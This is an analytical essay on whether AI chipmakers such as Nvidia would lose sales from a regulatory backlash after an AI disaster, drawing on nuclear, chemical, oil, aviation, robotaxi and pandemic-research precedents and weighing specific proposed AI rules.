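On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then destroyed the backup generators. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of 5.7 meters, but the tsunami was about 14 meters high. Japanese engineers had worried during construction that the generators stood too low, but TEPCO kept to General Electric's original plans, according to Csereklyei.

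A parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the government. Under Japanese law, only a nuclear plant's operator is liable for an accident, so General Electric, which supplied reactors to the plant, owed the victims nothing. Any sales that suppliers lost afterwards came from backlash rather than liability, which makes Fukushima a useful test of whether backlash alone hurts suppliers.

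Germany reacted most strongly to Fukushima. It shut eight reactors almost immediately and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, although the last three ran until April 2023. Germany had already decided in 2000 to give up nuclear power and had reversed that decision shortly before the accident, so it was returning to an earlier plan that still had strong support.

Siemens, which had built the entire German reactor fleet, announced in September 2011 that it would leave the nuclear business. DW's *Renouncing nuclear* reported that its chief executive, Peter Löscher, called this a response to Fukushima and to "the clear positioning of German society and politics". But Siemens had been withdrawing for a decade. World Nuclear News' *Siemens quits the nuclear game* recounts that Siemens merged its reactor business with that of France's Framatome in 2001 and pulled out of the resulting company, Areva,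 in 2009. It had also signed a clause restricting it from competing with Areva for four years, and a planned partnership with Russia's Rosatom had produced little. The accident may have ended Siemens' plans to return, but the company had no thriving reactor business to lose. It went on selling turbines that work equally well in gas and coal plants.

Areva, which sold both reactors and fuel, had much more at stake. By the end of 2011 customers had canceled orders worth €464 million, according to Areva (2012). That was about 1 percent of its order book, which grew over the year to €45.6 billion. Revenue fell by 2.6 percent. World Nuclear News' *Areva's ups and downs* reports that orders in the reactor and services division rose by 25 percent, mainly because of two contracts to replace old equipment in French plants. It also reports that Areva expected safety upgrades to cost €100 million to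 €200 million per reactor worldwide. Areva hoped to win part of that work.

Areva's profits look worse. It lost €2.42 billion in 2011, after a profit of €883 million in 2010, mostly because it wrote down the value of uranium mines and other assets by about €2 billion, according to AFP's *Fukushima disaster pushes France's Areva to record loss* (2012). Some of that loss reflected lower expectations for nuclear power. But Areva had also paid far too much for the mines in 2007 and would have had to write them down eventually.

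Uranium miners suffered the longest. A pound of uranium cost about $70 just before the Fukushima accident, $18 at its lowest in 2016 and $25 in 2019, according to Mining Weekly's *Cameco may cut uranium output further as demand stalls*. The Canadian miner Cameco closed four mines and shed 2,000 workers. Fukushima doesn't explain the whole fall, because heavy Chinese buying had pushed the price up in 2010 and miners were slow to cut production after the accident. The price did not stay above $100 until early 2024. Keen (2024) describes miners at that time reopening mines they had idled during the slump.

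New construction followed a different pattern, falling after Fukushima, partly recovering, and then falling again. Builders started work on 15 reactors in 2010 but only two in 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International. China, the largest builder, had suspended approvals while it reviewed safety. The number was back up to ten by 2013 and then fell to three in 2016, according to Dawn's *Number of new nuclear projects at decade low*. The first drop was mostly a pause, but the second is much harder to blame on Fukushima because it came five years after the accident, when reactors had also become more expensive.

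The uranium mining companies are the most troubling example for the chipmaker argument. They lost more than almost anyone else in the supply chain, and they could hardly have prevented it, because companies mining in Saskatchewan could not control the height of a seawall in Japan.

### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The gas killed at least 3,800 people and probably many more. Union Carbide, an American company, had supplied the plant's technology and held just over half the shares of the Indian subsidiary that owned the plant.

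A team of Union Carbide's American engineers inspected the plant in 1982 and reported serious hazards, including the risk of a toxic leak. Those warnings did not prevent the disaster, even though Union Carbide had far more control over its subsidiary than Nvidia has over a customer.

India passed a general environmental law in 1986. The same year, Bhopal and a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia prompted the US Congress to require companies to disclose which hazardous chemicals they stored and released. The US law gave companies a reason to be more careful, but they could still make and sell the same products. The industry also set up a voluntary safety program, Responsible Care, and kept growing, but Union Carbide did badly. It paid $470 million in a settlement with the Indian government, sold many of its businesses to fight off a takeover, and became part of Dow Chemical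 in 2001.

Investors did expect some cost to the rest of the industry. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that shares in other chemical companies fell after the leak, but less so for companies that had previously disclosed more about their environmental record. This is a rare hint that a good record can protect a company from an industry-wide scare, though companies that disclose more are not necessarily safer.

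The Deepwater Horizon accident led to a short ban. On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. BP was leasing the rig from Transocean for about half a million dollars a day, and another contractor, Halliburton, had cemented the well.

In late May the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf, which stopped work on 33 wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June, the government issued a new one in July, and it lifted that one in October, ahead of schedule. Officials then approved new wells slowly, issuing the first permit only at the end of February 2011. Rig owners who had nothing to do with the accident lost work for about nine months. Some could move their rigs elsewhere, and Diamond Offshore sent one to Egypt and another to the Republic of the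 Congo.

By 2012, drilling in the deep Gulf had largely recovered. Rig owners suffered much more after the price of oil collapsed in 2014, and several of the largest, including Diamond Offshore, went bankrupt. A rig owner in 2009 would have been right to worry more about the oil price than about a careless customer.

Halliburton had a chance to prevent the accident. Its engineer recommended 21 centralizers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the well so that cement flows evenly around it, but BP used six. Two days before the explosion, Halliburton sent BP the results of a computer model that predicted a severe gas-flow problem, but it still pumped the cement. Its laboratory tests had also suggested that the cement mixture was unstable, which it did not clearly tell BP. Halliburton went ahead even though it knew more about the danger than a chipmaker is ever likely to know about an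 AI model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX case allows a comparison between suppliers who depended on one customer and suppliers who had several. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019, and the US government let it fly again 20 months later. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for certifying new aircraft.

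Investigators blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's software and, to some extent, on the regulator that had approved it. The companies that made the engines and the fuselage had done nothing wrong, but they lost sales when Boeing cut production of the plane and then stopped it in January 2020.

Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages, got more than half of its revenue from the 737. It announced 2,800 layoffs in the month that production stopped. Its revenue fell from about $7.9 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2020, although the pandemic explains much of the drop. The plane's only engine comes from CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. General Electric said the grounding reduced its 2019 cash flow by $1.4 billion. But CFM also sells a version of the engine for the Airbus A320neo, so an airline that switched to Airbus might still buy from it.

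Few airlines could switch quickly from the Boeing 737 MAX because Airbus already had years of orders to fill, so many waited. Ryanair ordered another 75 MAX jets in December 2020, within weeks of US regulators clearing the model to fly again.

Nvidia's position is more like CFM's than Spirit's, because it sells to nearly all of the leading AI companies. If regulators stopped one of them from training models, the others could take over its customers and perhaps its place in the queue for chips.

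### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest thing to an AI precedent, and so far regulators have punished companies one at a time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found that the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was probably not the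 only cause.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits throughout. In March 2024, five months after Cruise lost its own, California allowed Waymo to charge for rides in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco. In August 2026 the state gave final approval for service across the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and throughout Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Two months later Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A company that supplied parts to every robotaxi operator would have lost Cruise as a customer while Waymo grew.

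Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On November 5, three more cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

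The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, where Fortune reported more than half a million rides a week in November. By the end of that month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that the company had no fix yet for one of them.

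California banned Waymo's cars from freeways despite their good safety record. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That record may help explain why the ban covered only freeways, but the simpler explanation is that the problem occurred there.

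In both cases California could act against a single company because every robotaxi company needs a permit, which the state can suspend or restrict. American frontier developers don't need a comparable permit to operate. After an AI disaster, officials who wanted to stop one reckless developer might have to wait for a new law, which would probably apply to its competitors as well. The robotaxi cases could therefore make the risk to chipmakers look smaller than it is.

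### Pandemic research

COVID-19 has killed millions of people, but for several years it led to almost no new limits on the kind of research that may have caused it. In this research, which critics call gain-of-function, virologists alter viruses to learn how they might become more dangerous. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory in Wuhan, China.

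Much smaller accidents had led to faster action. In 2014 dozens of workers at a US government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and other laboratories turned out to have mishandled dangerous samples. Nobody fell ill, but within months the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted three years. The cause of the accidents was obvious, and the government owned the laboratories involved.

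After COVID, comparable action took more than five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to pause it at home until a new policy was ready. The cause of the pandemic was still in dispute, although the CIA had begun to favor a laboratory origin a few months earlier, with low confidence. The political change in Washington probably had more to do with the order than any new evidence about the virus.

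This outcome complicates an argument in the forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, which says American laboratories escaped restrictions because COVID did not come from them. They escaped for years, but not permanently. One commenter suggests that the cause of an AI disaster could be just as hard to trace. In the commenter's example, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city, and some experts blame an AI system while others blame hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, the public is still unsure and nobody knows which AI was involved. Another commenter replies that if a large technology company had released the system under its own name, grieving families would know whom to blame, whatever officials wanted.

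Both outcomes are plausible, depending largely on the type of disaster. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack, the attack's origin could remain uncertain, as COVID's has, because human attackers use the same methods and have good reasons to hide. There would be no such uncertainty if a robot killed people in front of witnesses.

For a supplier that plans only a few years ahead, a five-year delay in the backlash is nearly as good as avoiding it entirely. A dispute over the cause of a disaster also weakens the incentive to screen buyers, since the backlash may come late or fall on the wrong companies.

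Pandemic research also provides the best example here of suppliers screening their buyers. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialized companies. In 2009, several of the largest of these companies formed a consortium whose members check both the customer and the genetic sequence before filling an order. They were mainly guarding against bioterrorism, and a respected laboratory with poor safety habits would pass their checks. Still, the consortium shows that competing suppliers can agree to turn away dangerous orders before a disaster happens.

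### Why some disasters hurt a whole industry

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to how it will affect the industry. The chemical industry kept growing after Bhopal killed thousands of people, while Three Mile Island slowed the licensing of American reactors even though it may have killed nobody.

Public dread explains more. Csereklyei cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found in 1987 that people rated nuclear power as dreaded and unknown. They saw its risks as uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to affect future generations, while experts rated the same risks far lower. People would probably react the same way to a disaster in which an AI system escaped human control, but not to a trading program that bankrupted a few banks, even if the program did more economic damage.

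Dread also affects whom people blame. After the Cruise accident, Californians could see another company running similar cars without hurting anyone, and the state punished Cruise, which had hidden the facts. After Chernobyl, many Europeans turned against reactors that did not have the Soviet reactor's fault. Clearly tracing a disaster to one company protects its competitors only if the public believes they are different. Otherwise, it gives people a reason to reject the whole technology.

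How much suppliers lose depends partly on what customers can switch to. If customers can switch to another company that uses the same technology, as Cruise's passengers could switch to Waymo, a supplier that sells to both loses little, but if they can switch to a different technology, everyone in the supply chain loses. Power companies that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas. Nobody had an immediate replacement for deepwater oil or pesticides, which may be why those industries recovered or never declined. People did most of AI's current work without it a few years ago, so the public could in principle go back, but that becomes less realistic as more companies reorganize themselves around AI.

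Governments that badly want a technology tend to keep it. In Csereklyei's data, concern about energy security was one of the main reasons countries built reactors. South Korea and Japan, which have few energy sources of their own, built many after Chernobyl, when most other countries were not building. Demand for reactors also survived Fukushima, but Western suppliers got little of it. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, 94 percent of the reactors started over the past decade had Chinese or Russian designs. An American chipmaker could face the same problem after an AI disaster if the United States restricted AI and China did not, especially since export controls already limit its sales in China.

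Government support is not guaranteed, because elected leaders also want to stay in office. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power after Three Mile Island and decided to close its reactors by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarizes, attributes the vote mainly to short-term party interests. After Chernobyl, which was far worse and much closer, the Swedish government resisted heavy public pressure to speed up the closures. About two-thirds of the plants were still running in 2010, so even an official decision to abandon a technology may hurt suppliers less than it first appears.

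Seven cases are too few to tell how much each of these conditions matters, particularly because the nuclear cases combine several of them. People feared reactors, did not distinguish between their makers, and had other ways to generate electricity.

### The disasters that nobody cites

These precedents are also a biased sample. People who predict a backlash against AI mention Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because the nuclear industry declined afterwards. They rarely mention disasters after which little changed, so the famous cases make backlash look more likely than it is.

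In January 1969 the core of an experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland, partly melted. The accident is rated level five on the seven-level international severity scale, the same as Three Mile Island, but few people outside Switzerland have heard of it. Csereklyei finds that reactor construction, if anything, increased in the following years. The working paper lists eight nuclear accidents of level five or higher, but only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear in arguments about AI. The others are imperfect comparisons, because several happened at military sites or before there was much of a commercial industry to damage. The Soviet Union also hid some of its accidents, so the public could not react to them at the time.

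Dam building and sales of security software also continued after disasters. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam in China, and the floods killed tens of thousands of people, more than the immediate deaths from all nuclear power accidents combined. China kept the details secret for years and went on to build the largest hydroelectric dam in the world. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Customers were furious with CrowdStrike but kept buying security software, and governments did not restrict it.

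In the famous collapses, the business was also often in trouble before the disaster. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, Siemens had been leaving nuclear power for ten years before Fukushima, and Cruise was losing billions of dollars before its accident. In such cases, it is easy to blame the disaster for a decline that was coming anyway. Oil companies, by contrast, badly wanted to drill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and they went back as soon as they could get permits. Demand for AI chips is similarly strong today.

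## Would rules after an AI disaster reduce chip purchases?

Some rules would reduce chip purchases, but most proposed AI rules would let developers keep buying about as many chips as before. The main exceptions are limits on new data centers, export controls and caps on the total computing power a developer may use. Lawmakers often respond to a disaster with existing proposals, so a chipmaker's losses would depend heavily on which proposals were ready at the time.

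### What Nvidia has told its investors

Companies listed in the United States must regularly report the risks to their business. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) warned that AI rules could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products" and leave it with fewer customers. It mentioned the EU's AI Act and new laws in several American states.

Nvidia also wrote that concerns about misuse of AI had already led to restrictions on products for training and running AI models, and that these had limited customers' ability to buy and use its systems. This deserves more weight than its warnings about future risks, because companies list almost any conceivable risk to protect themselves in court but have to be careful about what they present as fact. However, most of the restrictions Nvidia describes are export controls. They show that governments are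 willing to restrict chips directly, but the motive was mainly rivalry with China, not an accident at one of Nvidia's customers.

Nvidia missed the December 4 deadline for its next quarterly report, the first time it had missed one since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). It blamed weak internal controls and a board investigation of Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive in November. Investors therefore have no newer account of the risks from AI rules. Nvidia did rewrite about a third of the cautionary statement that came with its November results, but the additions quoted in footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) concern data center leases, lawsuits, investigations and the search for a new chief executive. They don't suggest that Nvidia had become more worried about AI rules.

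### Why sales could fall faster than the use of chips

A rule that makes developers use slightly less computing power could reduce chip sales by much more, because a fast-growing industry buys most of its chips to expand. Suppose operators have computing power $K$, want it to grow by a fraction $g$ in the next year, and retire a fraction $d$ of their chips. Their purchases are

$$Q = (g + d) \times K$$

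Suppose, for illustration, that chip buyers want 60 percent more computing power and retire 20 percent of their chips. They then buy new chips equal to 80 percent of what they already have. If a new rule freezes their total computing power at its present level, they buy only the 20 percent needed to replace old chips. Sales fall by three-quarters, even though buyers use as much computing power as before. Reactor makers had the same problem in the 1970s, when electricity demand kept growing but more slowly than utilities had expected.

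A chip shortage protects chipmakers from some of the effects of such rules. As long as customers want more chips than the industry can make, chipmakers that lose a few customers to a rule can sell those chips to others who are waiting.

Besides reducing sales, a backlash could leave Nvidia with losses on supplies it has agreed to buy and leases it has guaranteed. Its commitments to buy supplies had reached $390 billion by November, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia could also owe up to $105 billion on leases it has guaranteed for data centers in Ohio if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations there. If new rules bankrupted OpenAI, Nvidia might have to take over the leases or find another tenant. These losses would come soon after a disaster,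 so they would matter even to a company that plans only a few years ahead.

### The rules one by one

| Rule | What it would restrict | Likely effect on chip purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to large training runs | Training of the biggest new models | Small at first, larger if customers lose interest in existing models |
| Licenses above a training threshold | Models that take more than a set amount of computation | Small, unless officials refuse many licenses |
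| Limits on data centers | Places to install chips | Large, after a delay |
| Liability | Careless development and use | Small, mostly through fewer new companies |
| Mandatory testing | Release of untested models | Small, unless approval takes many months |
| Export controls | Sales to certain countries | Up to all sales in those countries |
| Required safety features | Chips without the features | Small at home, possibly large abroad |

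#### A halt to large training runs

Developers use chips both to train models and to run them for customers, and a halt to training would still let them run existing models. In early 2024 Nvidia estimated that about 40 percent of its data-center revenue over the previous year had come from chips for running models. That share has probably risen, because many more people now use AI.

Frontier developers use more of their computing power for research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A ban on large training runs would therefore affect only part of the $5 billion in computing, unless it also covered experiments.

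Some proposals do cover experiments but leave the total number of chips alone. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift much of it away from making models more capable. They illustrate this with an invented company:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
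|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In theory, then, a government could slow AI development considerably without reducing chip sales.

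The company would need customers for 2.7 times as much computing power. If it found a use for only half of the 45 percentage points it took from research, it would need 22.5 percent less computing power than planned. At the growth and retirement rates in the earlier illustration, its chip purchases would fall by 45 percent in the first year. The effect on chipmakers thus depends mainly on whether the public wants much more of the AI that already exists, which it might while chips are scarce.

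The effect on chip purchases would also depend on how the rules define research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, exclude many types of work from the limit, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety, but they note that a simpler definition would count everything an AI company does. Officials in a hurry after a disaster might prefer the simpler definition because it is easier to enforce, and it would cap the company's total use of chips.

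A long halt could also weaken demand indirectly. Companies buy chips partly because they expect future models to do things that current ones can't, and they might buy fewer if new models stopped coming out.

#### Licenses based on training computation

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. A licensing system could use the same threshold.

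A training run of that size needs fewer chips than one might expect. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

At about $30,000 each, the chips for one such run would cost $870 million, less than 1 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The estimate leaves out experiments and failed attempts, but even several times as many chips would be a small part of demand.

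Many leading models don't reach the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Some of those models advanced the frontier of what AI could do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. One reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

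Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said a training compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs may miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of his statement. He said relying on that threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ for large developers. That would bring more models under the rules, but a developer with a license could still buy as many chips as it liked.

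Kaplan's figures could also be bad for chipmakers. If officials conclude they can't identify dangerous models by the size of a training run, they may try to control something broader, such as total computing power or the sale of chips. backslashN worries that developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for proposed international agreements to monitor. A government with the same worry would want to monitor many more chip buyers. Computing power also remains an attractive target for regulation because, in Kaplan's view, it is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

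Some proposals would limit what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such limits useful but worse than other ways to slow AI down. These limits would be among the mildest options for a chipmaker, because a developer that reached the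 limit could use its chips for reinforcement learning instead.

#### Limits on data centers

A ban on new data centers would hurt chipmakers more directly than any limit on training, because customers have no use for chips they have nowhere to install. It is also one of the more plausible responses to a disaster, because lawmakers have already proposed state and national moratoriums, mostly over concerns such as electricity prices and noise. Moratoriums adopted for those reasons alone would not count as regulatory backlash.

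Sales would not stop immediately. A moratorium would probably exempt some buildings already under construction, and operators could keep buying chips to fill those for a year or two. They could also replace old chips in existing data centers. If they couldn't get more electricity, they would have a strong reason to buy the newest chips, which do more work with the same power.

A ban in one state would mostly move construction to other states. A national ban would push some of it abroad, where export rules might limit chip sales. Chipmakers would suffer most if several large countries acted together, which seems unlikely unless the disaster frightened all of them.

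#### Liability and mandatory testing

Liability would make developers pay for the harm their models caused, regardless of how many chips they owned, so a careful developer might buy as many chips as before. Small companies that could not afford insurance might give up or never start, which fits Nvidia's warning about fewer new entrants. If larger companies then served the same users, chipmakers would lose few sales.

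Mandatory testing would also cost developers much less than training and running their models. Delay is a greater danger, because if a regulator took a year to approve a new model, the chips bought to run it would lose much of their value unless the developer could use them for older models. After Three Mile Island, new requirements delayed reactors that had no other way to earn money. AI developers are in a better position because they can keep running their previous model while the next one is under review.

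#### Export controls

Export controls have cost Nvidia sales more clearly than any other type of rule. In April 2025, the US government extended its controls on exports to China to cover the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling there. As a result, Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on unneeded inventory and purchase commitments.

Washington later allowed some sales, but the Chinese government restricted them. US-licensed shipments of the H200, a more powerful chip, made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese data-center market and its absence was helping competitors challenge it worldwide. Even the possibility of further controls has reduced demand, because some customers prefer suppliers that Washington is less likely to restrict.

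Nvidia's total revenue still rose by 103 percent in the year to October 2026, because strong demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss of China, one of the world's largest markets. Nvidia might have sold even more without the controls.

A disaster could lead to new export controls if the culprits were foreign or had used chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Lawmakers could revive a similar rule much faster than they could design a new system for regulating AI models.

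#### Safety features in chips

Governments could also require chips to report their location, or to slow down or stop working if someone used them in a forbidden way. All American chipmakers would face the same requirement, so a customer in the United States could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. A foreign customer might buy Chinese chips instead.

A bill can reduce a supplier's sales even if it fails. After members of Congress proposed mandatory chip features, but before Congress had passed anything, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 had hidden weaknesses, which discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia replied that its chips had no such features.

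The features might also help sales. If a chip's location could be verified, the US government might allow exports that it would otherwise block. The features would also make buyer screening easier, because a supplier could detect some violations after the sale.

### Rules that could sell more chips

Some rules make customers buy more equipment. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led Congress to require double hulls on new oil tankers and phase out older single-hulled ones, which created work for shipyards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered airports to check all luggage for explosives by the end of 2002. The attacks made fewer people want to fly, which hurt aircraft makers, but companies that made luggage scanners sold many more of them.

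The same chips that run AI systems can also be used to check them. Developers need chips to test models, search conversations for signs of misuse and monitor AI agents while they work. Huang has argued that AI systems should monitor other AI systems, which would take a lot of computing power. If criminals attack with AI, banks and hospitals will want AI to defend them. After a disaster, armies and intelligence agencies may decide they need their own data centers so they don't depend on private companies.

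Rivalry with China also makes the US less likely to restrict AI companies after a disaster. A president who considered halting AI development would hear that China would take the lead. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and a government that sees AI as a race will be reluctant to limit its own companies. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island because it wanted energy security, and many American officials see AI as at least as important to national security.

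A strong objection to the backlash argument is that a disaster could increase demand for chips. The demand loss $L$ would then be negative, and a supplier that cares only about profit would have no reason to prevent the disaster.

The extra demand for safety work would have to be very large, though, to make up for serious limits on research. In Larsen and Dean's example, misuse checks and safety research grow from 8 percent of computing power to 22 percent. That increase replaces less than a third of what the company takes away from capabilities research. Customer demand has to replace the rest, and it may be weaker after a disaster. Military purchases could make up the difference, but governments usually take years to make purchases that large.

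Rivalry discourages limits on American developers, but it can also hurt chipmakers by encouraging limits on exports. One of the American bills that Nvidia listed in August could stop cloud companies from serving customers with parent companies in China. After a disaster, an American chipmaker might therefore keep its domestic customers but lose more of its foreign ones.

### What happened in 2026

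The year's incidents led to many calls for restraint but few rules that would affect chip purchases. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that by September the leading labs were asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they could not arrange alone.

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and it can use idle training chips to serve customers, so a delay of this length gives it little reason to buy fewer chips.

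The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU began working on the change before the Hugging Face incident, so the postponement was not a reaction to it. The rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would probably have had little effect on chip purchases anyway.

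International proposals were broader but less definite. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in November for a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Developers could meet all of these demands without giving up any chips, although the UN framework could still become stricter.

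Meanwhile, Nvidia reported better results than expected and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, from 70 percent to 75 percent, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026). Nvidia evidently did not expect the calls for a slowdown to reduce its sales much that year.

This fits the view that incidents lead mainly to promises, testing and oversight. But the incidents in 2026 were far smaller than the disaster in the backlash argument, and governments may act very differently after thousands of deaths. There is also no evidence from 2026 that fear of AI increases chip sales, because demand was already growing quickly for other reasons.

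### How investors reacted

Nvidia's shares can fall sharply when investors think AI will need fewer chips. On January 27, 2025, the company lost 17 percent of its market value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained cheaply. If investors expected an AI slowdown to reduce chip purchases, Nvidia's shares should fall when a slowdown becomes more likely.

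Such an effect is hard to see in late 2026 because of the trouble around Huang. Anthropic announced its delay after Huang had stepped down and four days before Nvidia missed its filing deadline. Inquisitr reported a 7.8 percent drop in Nvidia's shares along with the missed deadline, and MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) also linked the decline to the late filing. Kaplan published the training figures on the same day, and some investors might have taken them as another sign that AI needs fewer chips. The filing is the more obvious explanation, since accounting problems at any company worry investors.

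Comparing Nvidia with other suppliers would help separate the causes. A slowdown in AI would also hurt AMD and TSMC, whereas the investigation of Huang should hurt mainly Nvidia and might even help AMD. A researcher could apply the method from the Three Mile Island studies to all three companies' share prices on the days around Anthropic's announcement. If all three fell relative to the market, investors probably expected fewer chip sales. If only Nvidia fell, that would suggest the investigation was the cause. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the drop in December is not evidence that investors fear a backlash.

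### When disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and fairly rare event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events drew attention to a problem, but policy change depended largely on whether organized groups were ready to use that attention.

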